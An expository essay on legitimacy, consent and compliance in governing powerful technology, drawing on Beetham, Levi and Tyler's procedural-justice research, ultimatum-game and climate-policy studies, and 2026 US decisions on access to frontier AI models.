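# Legitimacy, Public Consent and Resistance in the Governance of Powerful Technology

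## What are legitimacy and consent, and why might governance depend on them?

Political legitimacy is the right of an authority to make decisions that bind other people. Consent is agreement that authorises such a decision. Philosophers have mostly discussed both in relation to the state, but the same questions arise when a government or a company controls a technology that could change how millions of people live. A control regime is the set of rules, monitoring and penalties that restrict or oversee a technology. Its durability is its ability to keep working for years, despite changes of government and attempts at evasion. One view is that a control regime will not last if many people think it illegitimate. Another is that force, habit and the lack of alternatives are enough to sustain it.

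The American handling of advanced AI models in 2026 shows how questions of legitimacy and consent arise in practice. The leading AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had each built a cybersecurity model and offered it only to chosen partners, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar group called Daybreak. In July the broadcaster CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the government had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. The White House called participation "voluntary", but *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that CNBC's sources disputed this, so it was unclear whether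 the developers were obeying an order.

According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, companies coveted a place in the "trusted partner" programme because members got the most advanced models before the public did. Everyone else had no say in who was chosen. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, an opinion piece from October, Austin (2026) complained that a handful of executives and officials were making high-stakes decisions in closed meetings. The criticism extended beyond the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary, "morally binding" agreement that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September.

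Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from most people may well be wise. Whether the people who made that decision were entitled to make it is a separate question.

### Moral and perceived legitimacy

Moral legitimacy is an authority's actual right to rule, whatever people think of it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those governed that an authority has the right to decide and ought to be obeyed. An authority can have one without the other. Someone who objects that the White House had no right to choose the partners is questioning its moral legitimacy, while someone who says that few Americans believe it had that right is describing its perceived legitimacy.

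Writers on technology often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or competence. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) examined the literature on automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a job interview. They found that some theorists equate legitimacy with public acceptance, and others with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. They argue that public acceptance is a poor guide because people can be wrong. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all seemed reputable until their misconduct came out. Competence doesn't confer legitimacy either. You might manage a spendthrift friend's money much better than the friend does, but that wouldn't entitle you to manage it. By the same reasoning, even if the White House picked better partners than Anthropic would, it would still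 have to explain why the choice was the government's to make.

Stone and Mittelstadt still consider perceived legitimacy useful, because people's willingness to support a system depends on it. This sense of legitimacy matters most for a system's durability. For example, an inspector with a moral right to enter a laboratory will get little help from staff who do not recognise that right.

The German sociologist Max Weber held that every system of authority depends on its subjects' belief in its legitimacy, and most social scientists followed him. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argues that if legitimacy is just belief, rulers can manufacture it with good public relations, and scholars cannot explain why people who believed last year are protesting this year. For Beetham,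 power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, whether or not they have yet drawn that conclusion. His example is the British electoral system. Voters went on believing that elections should represent them while the results drifted further from the votes cast, so the system was losing legitimacy before the public noticed.

Beetham sets three criteria, and power can fail each in its own way:

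| What legitimate power requires | What its absence amounts to |
|---|---|
| Rulers gain and use power according to established rules | Illegitimacy: they break the rules |
| Beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules | Legitimacy deficit: the rules and the beliefs have come apart |
| The ruled, or the most important among them, express consent through their actions | Delegitimation: they withdraw consent |

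The AI access list looks weak on at least the second row. Americans broadly share the belief that public power should be accountable to the public, and Austin objects that the government's dealings with AI companies involved no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote.

Beetham's test also differs from moral legitimacy, because it measures an authority against its own society's standards, which may be bad. He grants that Weber's followers may deserve more of the blame than Weber, who did study people's grounds for belief. Beetham's test is still useful for judging durability because it examines the gap between rules and shared beliefs. Where that gap is wide, perceived legitimacy is vulnerable even if opinion surveys still show support.

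### Consent, compliance and resistance

Consent can be express, tacit or hypothetical. People give express consent through an act that everyone understands as agreement, as when residents vote to allow a data centre in their town. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, as when a company treats continued use of its chatbot as acceptance of new terms. Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to if asked, as when a minister defends a secret safety test by saying that no sensible person would object. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known modern version of hypothetical consent, in which power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject.

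Beetham counts only express consent, and he counts it even when the motive is selfish, because the public act creates an obligation. Stone and Mittelstadt ask for more. Consent must be informed, and it must be voluntary, which requires reasonable alternatives. A defendant whose court uses risk-scoring software has no other court to go to. Tacit consent has a similar weakness in digital life. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, recalls being free to choose which stories to read on a screen without knowing why those stories had appeared. Choosing from a menu is thin evidence of agreement to the way somebody else wrote it. (Some philosophers doubt that citizens have ever consented to their governments in any of these senses.)

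People also judge an authority by how fairly it treats them. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made, including whether the authority hears people out, stays neutral, treats them with respect and gives reasons. A company left off the access list has received some procedural fairness if it is told why and can appeal. Distributive fairness concerns who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens, such as whether a town with a data centre gets cheaper power in return for the noise.

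Much obedience falls somewhere between consent and fear. The political scientist Margaret Levi coined the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for cases where people choose to obey as long as the authority keeps its commitments and others obey too, but can be punished if they don't. A taxpayer who pays in full, but would stop if the neighbours got away with paying nothing, complies quasi-voluntarily. So does an AI company that reports its accidents as long as its rivals report theirs. Levi uses the term "contingent consent" when the government asks for something the law does not require, such as volunteering for the army.

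Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, separates a trustworthy government from a legitimate one. A trustworthy government keeps its promises, acts fairly and delivers what it said it would. A legitimate one can also appeal to widely accepted reasons for holding power and for its policies. The difference shows in what it takes to make someone obey:

- A person who thinks the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate obeys only under coercion.
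- A person who thinks it trustworthy obeys if it will make free-riders obey as well.
- A person who thinks it both trustworthy and legitimate obeys without coercion and without any assurance about others.

All three may file the same tax return, so an observer who sees only the return cannot tell which person filed it or how that person would act if enforcement lapsed.

Perceived betrayal is the belief that a trusted party broke a promise or used its position against those who relied on it. For example, in Levi's account, many French-speaking Canadians refused to serve in the world wars. They thought the federal government had broken its promises of bilingual education and respect for their language, and they held that it could conscript them only if an enemy invaded Canada.

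Public refusal of that kind is open resistance, as are protest, litigation, hostile votes, strikes and violence. The people who marched through central London on 21 November 2026 to demand better AI safety were resisting openly. Covert resistance is hidden, often behind outward obedience, and includes evasion, concealment, foot-dragging and secret development. A laboratory that trains a larger model than it declares to the regulator is resisting covertly. Levi cautions against reading motives into such conduct, since people also break rules out of greed, laziness or ignorance. A company that hides a model to save money, for example, may have no view on the regulator's right to know.

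### Consent to a technology and consent to its controls

The London marchers wanted better controls on AI. This is easy to miss because news reports tend to group all anger about AI together. People can consent to a technology without consenting to its controls, or the reverse. Consent to a technology is agreement to its development and use, while consent to its controls is agreement to the rules that restrict it and to the people who make those rules.

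Adam Thierer accepts AI but opposes far-reaching political control of it. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for such control, and argues against heeding them this time. Many Americans lean the other way. Austin cites a poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Hostility to AI therefore doesn't imply opposition to regulating it, and may be regulators' best source of public support.

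A person can want controls in general and still think a particular institution has no right to impose them. Austin, for example, wants AI regulated but rejects both the White House's improvised arrangements and the industry's plan for a standards body funded by the laboratories. Pollsters who ask only whether "AI should be regulated" will miss this distinction.

### Whose cooperation a control regime needs

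A control regime needs help from several groups, and each can withhold something different. The public votes for or against the politicians who maintain the rules and puts up with drawbacks such as slower access to useful products. Workers inside AI companies run the safety tests and are often the first to know when an employer cheats. Firms hold the records and expertise that a regulator lacks. Enforcers, such as inspectors and prosecutors, have to do their jobs with some conviction. Other states can honour the same limits or host developers who want to escape them.

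As a rule of thumb, Beetham suggests that how much legitimacy matters in a relationship depends on the quality of cooperation required. Slave owners and early factory masters could do without it because the work took little skill and workers were easy to replace. A schoolteacher needs it, because a teacher who has to spend the lesson keeping order can't teach. Checking whether a crate of chips crossed a border is more like the factory case, while finding out what a new model can do is more like the classroom, because it depends on engineers who could quietly run a weaker test. Beetham also warns against assuming that a government can keep its enforcers loyal while the rest of the population turns against it. He cites Iran in 1979, where the army's loyalty crumbled under repeated mass protest.

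### The argument in four links

The case for thinking that durable governance depends on legitimacy and consent can be broken into four claims:

1. Unfair gains or broken promises lower perceived legitimacy.
2. Lower perceived legitimacy reduces willing compliance.
3. Enforcement cannot cheaply replace the compliance that is lost.
4. The control regime therefore weakens, changes or falls.

Each of the four claims can be true in one setting and false in another, and the argument holds only where all four are true. If each were true in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all four would be true together in only about two cases out of five.

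The reasoning behind link 1 goes back at least to 1775, when the French minister Turgot feared that unequal taxes had left taxpayers too distrustful of the government, and of one another, to accept his reforms. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) use this example in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* to illustrate how unfair treatment can make an authority lose its standing. Evidence would count against link 1 if it showed that people rated an authority's right to decide just as highly after learning that the gains were lopsided or that officials had broken their word. So would evidence that the influence runs the other way, with people quicker to call an authority's decisions unfair because they already dislike it.

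For link 2, Levi and colleagues propose that people who judge a government trustworthy and its procedures fair come to feel obliged to obey it, and that this feeling leads them to obey. The step from obligation to obedience is harder to establish, because researchers often have to ask people whether they would comply instead of observing whether they do. Link 2 would fail if people who doubted an authority broke its rules no more often than people who respected it, when both groups faced the same risk of getting caught.

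Link 3 is about cost. Levi and colleagues argue that a government without legitimacy has to spend heavily on watching people, rewarding those who obey and punishing those who don't. Beetham's point about quality adds to that cost, because fear can make an engineer submit a report but not write a good one. A regime that lost public trust but kept compliance steady with modest spending on inspections, fines or technical monitoring would be evidence against this link. Such cases seem most likely where a technology depends on a few large, visible facilities, and least likely where inspectors need insiders to volunteer what they know.

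Link 4 is the easiest to believe but the hardest to test. Beetham argues that a regime resting on force alone can collapse quickly once people suspect that its rulers have lost the will to use it. Some political scientists reply that legitimacy has no bearing on whether a regime survives. Judging between them risks circularity, because if the only sign that people had rejected a regime is that it fell, link 4 is true by definition. The word "changes" is also ambiguous, since a regulator that answers protests by giving the public a hearing has changed, and may last longer for it. A proper test needs to measure perceived legitimacy before the trouble starts and define in advance what counts as weakening. A control regime that most people rejected on that measure, but that still restricted the technology decades later, would be strong evidence against the link.

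## Do people comply because they think an authority legitimate?

Link 2 is the claim that people obey less willingly when they stop believing in an authority's right to decide. Most of the research on it concerns police and courts. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who shaped that research more than anyone else, began by challenging the idea that people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment.

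### Tyler's theory

Suppose an officer pulls a driver over for speeding. In Tyler's account, the driver judges the officer's conduct as well as the fine. Tyler's *Obeying the Law in America* reports that people want a hearing, neutrality and respect, and also look for signs that the official is honest and has considered their needs. If the stop goes well on these counts, the driver becomes more likely to think that the police have a right to be obeyed. A driver who believes this later slows down on an empty road because the law requires it, even though a ticket is very unlikely.

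The theory is therefore that fair treatment raises perceived legitimacy, which raises compliance above the level that fear would produce. Link 2 is the effect of perceived legitimacy on compliance.

Tyler's best example of the first step comes from a Chicago traffic court. Judges often dismissed the cases of people who turned up in person, reasoning that the trip to court was punishment enough for a minor offence. The defendants left with no fine and no record, but Tyler found that they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision on it. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, traces the underlying idea to Tyler's work with the psychologist E. Allan Lind. They argued that people read fair treatment as a sign of their standing in the community, and care about that standing more than most theories of self-interest allow.

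Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that punishment often deters, mainly when people think they are certain to be caught. His complaint is about the effort needed to make them think so. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, observe that police can cut crime by concentrating officers in a few places, but struggle to keep them there. When public attention shifts to other crimes and other streets, the officers move too, and the threat of being caught fades in the places they left.

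### The Chicago study

Tyler (1990), *Why People Obey the Law*, used a 1984 telephone survey of 1,575 Chicago residents to test the theory. Interviewers asked residents what they thought of the city's police and courts, whether they had dealt with either in the past year, and how far they complied with the law. A year later the interviewers called back a random subset of 804, which let Tyler check whether people whose opinion of the authorities had dropped were also breaking more laws than before.

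People who thought the authorities legitimate reported more compliance, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought they were to be caught and punished. This is close to the test that link 2 has to pass. Personal morality influenced compliance most, followed by legitimacy, with the risk of punishment last. People's views about legitimacy depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair.

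*Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a largely admiring review of the book, advised caution about the two-wave results in particular. Only 291 people in the second wave had had an encounter with the police or courts in which they had a personal stake, and more than one causal explanation could fit the same figures. Self-reports are also a problem. Someone who likes to appear law-abiding may exaggerate both their respect for the police and their own good behaviour, and the two would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

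### What the surveys show when pooled

Researchers have since repeated Tyler's questions in many countries. A 2019 meta-analysis combined 196 correlations from 95 samples in 64 studies, covering about 112,000 people. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they move together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation they have in common.

| Relationship | Pooled correlation | Variation in common |
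|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness and perceived legitimacy | 0.47 | about 22% |
| Perceived legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | about 2% |
| Procedural fairness and compliance | 0.10 | about 1% |

People who think the police are fair are much more likely to think them legitimate, but perceived legitimacy explains only 2% of the variation in whether people obey the law. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler argues against deterrence by citing a review in which the perceived risk of punishment explained about 5% of the variation in drug use, which he treats as a small influence. By that standard, the influence of legitimacy is small too. The two figures come from different behaviours and different kinds of study, so they can't settle which motive is stronger.

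Raising a citizen's opinion of police fairness by one standard deviation would take them from an average opinion to rating the police fairer than about five out of six people do. If every step in the theory is causal, a rough calculation (0.47 × 0.14) suggests that this would raise the citizen's compliance by about a fifteenth of a standard deviation. Across millions of people, that could still be worth pursuing as policy, and crude survey questions probably hide some of the real effect. But it is much smaller than we would expect if a regime had to collapse once people doubted it.

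Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, give the theory better support. In those studies, fairness still predicted legitimacy, and legitimacy still predicted compliance, but any influence of fairness on compliance that did not pass through legitimacy was no longer statistically detectable. Tyler's theory predicts this pattern. The correlation between legitimacy and compliance was also stronger over time than in one-off surveys, which is unusual because answers given years apart normally correlate less than answers given on the same day.

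The analysis had only 12 longitudinal samples, though, and just five measured fairness, legitimacy and compliance together. It found modest signs that weak results on legitimacy and compliance had gone unpublished. Timing may also have made the direct link between fairness and compliance look weaker, because one study asked about those two six years apart, but about legitimacy and compliance only four years apart. The same pattern could also appear if people's beliefs about legitimacy came first and influenced how fair things later seemed to them.

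### Legitimacy or belonging?

A larger meta-analysis, of 123 studies and about 201,000 people, examined why fairness and legitimacy go together. One explanation is shared identity. When an officer treats people well, they feel they belong to the community the officer represents, and people tend to accept the authorities of a group they belong to. Police legitimacy had a pooled correlation of 0.41 with procedural fairness and 0.39 with social identity, and each remained associated with legitimacy after controlling for the other. Identifying with the police was more strongly correlated with legitimacy (0.55) than identifying with a nation or a neighbourhood was.

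The evidence that fairness works by creating this sense of belonging is weaker. The indirect route, from fairness through identity to legitimacy, had an estimated strength of 0.08, compared with 0.43 for the direct route. Only 19 samples included all the measurements needed for that comparison, and most came from Britain and Australia.

This analysis examined legitimacy but not compliance. *Obeying the rules of the road* (2014) did examine compliance, by asking motorists how likely they were to break traffic laws. The threat of sanctions and people's sense of what is right both helped to explain the answers. But social identity, rather than legitimacy, connected fair treatment with compliance. If this holds more widely, link 2 may be slightly wrong about the mechanism. Some people may follow a rule because they see it as belonging to people like them, without any particular view about who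 had the right to make it.

### Does changing official conduct change behaviour?

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have made the most persistent criticism of this research. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they accept that fairness, legitimacy and compliance are associated, but argue that no one has shown that fairer treatment by the police makes people obey the law more.

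The association could arise in several other ways. Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, set out to investigate two of them. People who already respect the police may judge an officer's behaviour more kindly, and people who already obey the law may think better of both the officer and the institution. Thacher adds that there could be a common cause, because someone who learned early in life to value social order may later both trust the police and obey the law. There is some evidence that beliefs about legitimacy affect perceptions of fairness. In a study of 18-year-old men with long records of delinquency, beliefs about legitimacy predicted how fair the men thought the system was a year later, but their views on fairness did not predict their later beliefs about legitimacy.

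Nagin and Telep's main argument is that a person's view of the police builds up over a lifetime, from family, neighbourhood, culture and history, so one courteous traffic stop is unlikely to change it much. They also doubt that better manners will reduce crimes such as robbery and assault, because people recognise the laws against those acts as right whatever they think of the local police. They still want officers to treat people fairly, because they think fair treatment has social value whether or not it cuts crime. They say critics misread them as simply asking for more randomised experiments.

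People's perceptions of officials can also differ from how those officials behave. Thacher describes a study in which Robert Worden and Sarah McLean compared video footage of police encounters with citizens' survey answers. The answers were a poor guide to how the officers had behaved. The fairness observers saw on film influenced trust much less than the outcome of the encounter did. A department could therefore improve its conduct without changing people's opinion of it, even if opinion does affect compliance.

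National trends raise a similar doubt. Tyler and colleagues report that violent crime in the United States fell by 48% after 1993, while the share of Americans with strong confidence in the police barely moved, from 52% in 1993 to 53% in 2014. They use these figures to argue that controlling crime does not by itself earn trust. The figures also show that compliance with some of the most important laws can improve greatly while perceived legitimacy stays flat. This doesn't refute link 2, since many other things affect crime, but it suggests that legitimacy was not the main cause of the decline.

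### Field trials

The natural way to answer Nagin and Telep is to change how officials behave and measure the effects. *Procedural justice and police legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett, Davis and colleagues, 2013) reviewed police programmes that tried to do this. It included any programme in which officers talked with citizens to improve legitimacy, or used at least one ingredient of fair procedure. Satisfaction and confidence improved, people thought procedures fairer, and a combined measure of compliance and cooperation rose. Legitimacy also rose, but this was the only effect that was not statistically significant.

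That exception matters because fair treatment is supposed to increase compliance by making an authority seem more legitimate. Mazerolle and colleagues acknowledge that legitimacy is complicated to measure, and the exception may partly reflect how researchers measured it. The programmes also varied widely. Several involved community policing, neighbourhood watch schemes or restorative justice, in which offenders meet their victims, so extra services and attention may have contributed to the improvement, along with the style of conversation.

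Mazerolle also led a more tightly controlled trial in Queensland, Australia, at roadside checkpoints where police tested drivers for alcohol. At randomly chosen checkpoints, officers followed a script in which they explained why they were there, told drivers they had been stopped at random, asked for their ideas about police priorities and thanked them. Thacher reports that the script modestly improved people's views of how fair the police were and their self-reported compliance, but that a similar trial in Scotland did not produce these effects.

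Even a successful trial of this kind leaves part of the theory untested, because researchers can randomly assign a script but not a belief in legitimacy. The second step still rests on a correlation among people who happened to form different beliefs. To address this, Posch's thesis reanalysed the Scottish trial using causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate stage. Posch also ran five experiments on people recruited online in Britain and the United States, and concluded that procedural fairness is central to how contact with the police affects people's views. This is some of the better causal evidence for the theory, although an online participant has much less at stake than a driver at a checkpoint.

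The most ambitious recent trial measured crime as well as attitudes. In *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues worked with police in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly divided 120 crime hot spots, small areas with a lot of crime, into two equal groups and assigned 28 officers to them. Officers in one group of hot spots were trained intensively in procedural fairness and encouraged to build trust while reducing crime. Officers in the other group concentrated only on reducing crime.

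The trained officers behaved more fairly and made far fewer arrests. Crime incidents in their hot spots fell by 14% relative to the other hot spots. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force. But the two groups of residents did not differ significantly in how procedurally fair or legitimate they considered the police to be.

So fairer policing went with less crime, as Tyler would expect, but without the change in belief that he thinks causes the reduction. Perhaps most residents never met the trained officers, and too few of those who did changed their minds for a survey to detect. Perhaps the drop in arrests mattered more than the politeness, because it spared people a bad outcome. With only 28 officers, a few unusually good ones could also have affected the results. Whatever the explanation, the trial is better evidence for the benefits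 of fair treatment than for link 2.

### Beyond the police

A case from American tax history is closer to a regulator's work. In the late nineteenth century, agents of the federal Bureau of Internal Revenue had to enforce the liquor tax in places where many people made their own liquor. Thacher summarises the historian Wilbur Miller's study of how they managed it. At first the agents could hardly do their jobs, because neighbours warned moonshiners when a tax collector was coming and few people would serve as informants, witnesses or jurors.

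The Bureau eventually won the cooperation it needed by limiting its own power. It tacitly agreed to pursue only people who knew they were breaking the law, offered generous clemency and restricted the seizure of property. Thacher's point is that the agents gained legitimacy by changing what they did, while procedural fairness mainly concerns how they did it. A single historical case has no control group, and the moonshiners may have had other reasons to give in. But it fits the Bureau's problem better than the survey research does, because what the agents lacked was help. (Evasion of an unpopular tax is a subject of its own, as Britain's poll tax later showed.)

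Tyler and colleagues think legitimacy matters most when authorities need people's help. In a national sample of Americans, legitimacy had more influence relative to rewards and punishments on cooperation with the police, such as reporting crimes and giving evidence, than on compliance. An AI regulator would need a lot of this kind of help from company insiders.

The findings hold less consistently across countries and institutions. In the 2019 meta-analysis, the connection between legitimacy and compliance was weaker outside North America and when the questions covered courts or prisons as well as the police. *Legitimacy versus morality*, a study of why people in China obey the law, found that legitimacy influenced compliance inconsistently across four groups of laws, while the expected severity of punishment mattered for all four. Hamilton suspected from the start that Tyler's results might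 hold only in stable and prosperous democracies. She wrote that when people are short of potatoes, letting them speak freely about potatoes may not help the authorities for long.

Punishment is a more practical way to enforce rules against companies than against citizens. Tyler and colleagues note that deterrence works best on a small group of known people, and where somebody else keeps records. Workers find it hard to hide their wages from the tax authority because their employers report them too. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and their chip suppliers and power companies could confirm roughly how much computing they do. A regulator might use those records to enforce a cap on computing power even if every executive thought the cap illegitimate. A company's internal safety tests would be harder to check because nobody outside the company has a record of them.

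In other respects, fair treatment might achieve more with companies than it does with drivers. Nagin and Telep's argument about lifelong opinions applies less to a new agency, because nobody grew up with it and its inspectors deal with the same engineers every month. Their point about robbery also favors fair treatment here. Most people would condemn robbery under any government, but few feel guilty about failing to register a training run, so compliance with that rule depends more on respect for whoever made it. No trial has yet tested this on technology companies, so it remains a reasonable guess.

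A company's lawyers, executives and engineers also each have their own opinions about legitimacy, and they answer to the company as well as to the regulator. In police departments, too, Tyler and colleagues found that many patrol officers question the legitimacy of their superiors. An engineer who respects the regulator but distrusts management may report a model the company is hiding, while a colleague with the opposite loyalties may help hide it.

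## Do people reject rules when they think the gains are unfairly shared?

The drivers and defendants in Tyler's research cared a great deal about how officials treated them. People can also object to a rule because of who benefits from it and who bears the burden. Link 1 predicts that an authority loses standing when people think it has shared the gains unfairly. Economists use a simple laboratory game to measure how much people will give up to refuse an unfair share.

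### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) gets a sum of money, say $10, and offers part of it to a stranger (the responder). If the responder accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept even one cent, and a proposer who expected this would offer no more.

Real players offer more, and reject more offers, than purely self-interested players would. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders reject low offers much more often. In *Money talks*, a small laboratory experiment, they rejected 47% of offers of a fifth of the money, but only 5% of even splits. Someone who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to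 stop the other player from getting $8.

At those rejection rates, a proposer who tries to keep $8 will earn $4.24 on average (53% of $8), while one who splits the money evenly will earn $4.75 (95% of $5). Generous offers are therefore poor evidence that proposers care about fairness, because, as *Social preferences across different populations* points out, proposers may simply fear rejection. Refusals are better evidence that responders care about it, since a responder who plays only once gains no money by refusing.

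People will also give up money over unfairness to somebody else, though less readily than over unfairness to themselves. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* describes a version of the ultimatum game with a third player, who receives a share but has no say. When a human proposer treated the responder fairly but shortchanged the third player, the typical responder accepted only about half the offers. When the responder was shortchanged instead, that fell to a third.

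It is less clear whether responders were punishing the proposer or just disliked the result. In *Money talks*, they rejected 34% of offers from humans and 18% of offers from computers, which suggests they mainly minded that someone had chosen to treat them badly. In the three-person game, however, responders accepted human and computer offers about equally often.

One reason not to read too much into the game is that what counts as an insulting offer varies from place to place. CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, which many people elsewhere would accept.

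The stakes are also usually small. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) used much larger sums than earlier studies had, and found that rejections became rare as the stakes became very large. Refusing a fifth of $10 on principle costs only $2, but a fifth of $100,000 would change most people's lives. If a new technology made everyone much richer, many people might accept a small share of the gains while still thinking the split unfair.

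Finally, the responder can cancel the whole deal by refusing it, whereas a citizen who refuses to pay an unfair tax is fined and the tax stays in force. The game shows that people are willing to make sacrifices to reject an unfair deal, but not that they would do so against an authority that can punish them.

### Fairness and support for climate policy

Climate policy provides evidence about real rules. A 2022 meta-analysis combined 89 datasets, covering 119,465 people in 33 countries, to find out what goes along with support for climate taxes and laws. Of the 15 factors it covered, perceived fairness had the strongest relationship with support. Some of the others were:

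| What researchers measured | Correlation with support | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the policy is fair | 0.65 | about 42% |
| Belief that the policy is effective | 0.54 | about 29% |
| Concern about climate change | 0.48 | about 23% |
| Trust | 0.23 | about 5% |
| Knowledge about climate change | 0.14 | about 2% |

The figure for fairness is far higher than the 0.14 linking police legitimacy with compliance, but the comparison overstates the strength of the fairness link, because two opinions about the same tax, given in the same survey, will usually agree more closely than an opinion and a person's conduct.

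In exploratory comparisons within the data, support had a correlation of 0.73 with fairness across society but only 0.17 with fairness "for me", so people seem to judge a climate policy mainly by how it treats everyone. Fairness was also more strongly correlated with support for regulations (0.78) than for taxes and other economic measures (0.57), which is relevant to technology because most controls on it are regulations. Support was more strongly correlated with trust in the courts and agencies that carry out policy (0.43) than with trust in politicians (0.21). Almost two thirds of the data came from Europe and none from South America, so these figures may not apply everywhere.

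Other research suggests that people care more about their own position than this. In *Carbon tax acceptability with information provision and mixed revenue uses*, whether people thought a carbon tax was fair depended more on how they expected it to affect themselves than on its expected effect on poor households. People also adjust their principles to suit their interests. According to *EU climate action through an energy poverty lens*, someone who would have to help pay compensation to poor households may come to believe that it is fair not to compensate them. So when people complain that a tax is unfair to society, they may partly be objecting to what it would cost them.

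As with the police surveys, the correlation can't establish which opinion came first. A man who opposes a carbon tax because he drives a lot may tell a pollster it is unfair because that sounds more respectable than complaining about petrol prices. To find out whether unfairness reduces support, researchers have to vary how fair the policy is and measure whether support changes.

### Making a tax unfair on purpose

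*Limiting support for environmental policies* (Bergquist, 2024) reports four experiments in which each participant read about one version of an environmental tax and said whether they would support it. Some read a baseline version, while others read one that was much more expensive, did almost nothing for the environment, or put most of the burden on ordinary citizens and the poor.

The largest experiment tested support for a carbon tax among 1,398 Americans. In the baseline version, corporations and the rich paid most of the tax, and 61% of participants supported it. Support was about 7 points lower for the ineffective tax, 16 points lower for the expensive one, and 55 points lower for the unfair one, which 328 of 351 people did not support.

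Participants read a randomly assigned version, so their existing opinions can't explain the gap. This is strong evidence that an unfair split can destroy support for a policy. The size of the drop is less informative, since few governments would announce that the poor will pay most of a new tax. The unfair version also hurt most participants personally, so the experiment couldn't separate unfairness to others from unfairness to oneself. Bergquist acknowledges that the design suited a liberal idea of fairness. In a small reanalysis, people who thought an equal split between rich and poor was fair were more conservative than those who thought the poor should pay less.

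The last experiment compared unfair shares with unfair procedures among 495 people in the United States, Britain and India. An unfair split reduced support by 57 points. An unfair procedure reduced it by 9, which was too little to rule out chance. The test was lopsided, which weakens the apparent conflict with Tyler's finding that people care a lot about procedure. Participants who read about the unfair procedure rated the tax's implementation only slightly less fair, while those who read about the unfair split marked it down much more. They apparently took a bad outcome as a sign of a bad process, much as citizens' trust in the police depended more on how an encounter ended than on how the officers behaved.

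The same experiment comes closest to testing link 1. People who read about the unfair split had less trust in the policymakers who would implement the tax. However, trust isn't the same as perceived legitimacy, and Bergquist didn't ask whether the government had the right to impose the tax. Participants may also have rated the policymakers lower to be consistent with having just rejected their tax. Because the tax was hypothetical, nobody had to decide whether to pay it, evade it or protest like France's Yellow Vests.

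Fairer design can help reduce opposition. In the master's thesis *En Route Towards Fairer Burden Sharing*, Schönning Landin (2025) asked 178 Swedish residents about an increase in fuel tax. They thought the increase fairer when it was combined with a new carbon tax on luxury transport. But Schönning Landin also cites an earlier Swedish experiment in which targeting the wealthy reduced support, and research suggesting that fairness matters more to a carbon tax's opponents than to its supporters, who mostly back it because they think it necessary. If that is right, unfairness can defeat a policy even when fairness alone would not win enough support for it. Rebates are another remedy, although Fremstad and colleagues (2022) found that political messages can weaken or cancel their effect on support.

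### When a firm replaces workers with machines

A carbon tax is a burden that a government chooses to impose. With new technology, some people often gain and others lose without any government decision, as when a factory owner buys machines and lays off staff. If people resent lopsided gains in general, they should resent these gains too.

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested this on about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a manufacturer that was introducing labour-saving technology, and then rated how fair its decision was, from 1 (strongly disagree that it was fair) to 5 (strongly agree). What they read about the consequences varied:

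- One group read only about the costs. A worker with 20 years at the firm predicted that up to 150 people would lose their jobs and that the rest would have to accept lower wages. The average fairness rating was 3.23.
- A second group read that some jobs would go and others would appear, and that prices could fall. Its average was 3.68.
- A third group saw tables with specific figures for jobs, wages and prices. Its average was 3.37.

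Even the people who heard only bad news leaned slightly towards calling the decision fair. The third group's result is more striking because it saw very unequal outcomes. In the average scenario, skilled workers' pay rose by 38% while low-skilled workers' pay fell by 25%, and half of the 200 low-skilled workers lost their jobs. This group still rated the decision a little above the middle of the scale.

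Prices influenced them most. The average rating was 3.52 when the product became 50% cheaper and 3.19 when its price stayed the same. People may see a price cut as fair because it shares the gains with everyone who buys the product. They may also favor it out of self-interest, because it benefits them even though they probably don't work at the factory. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

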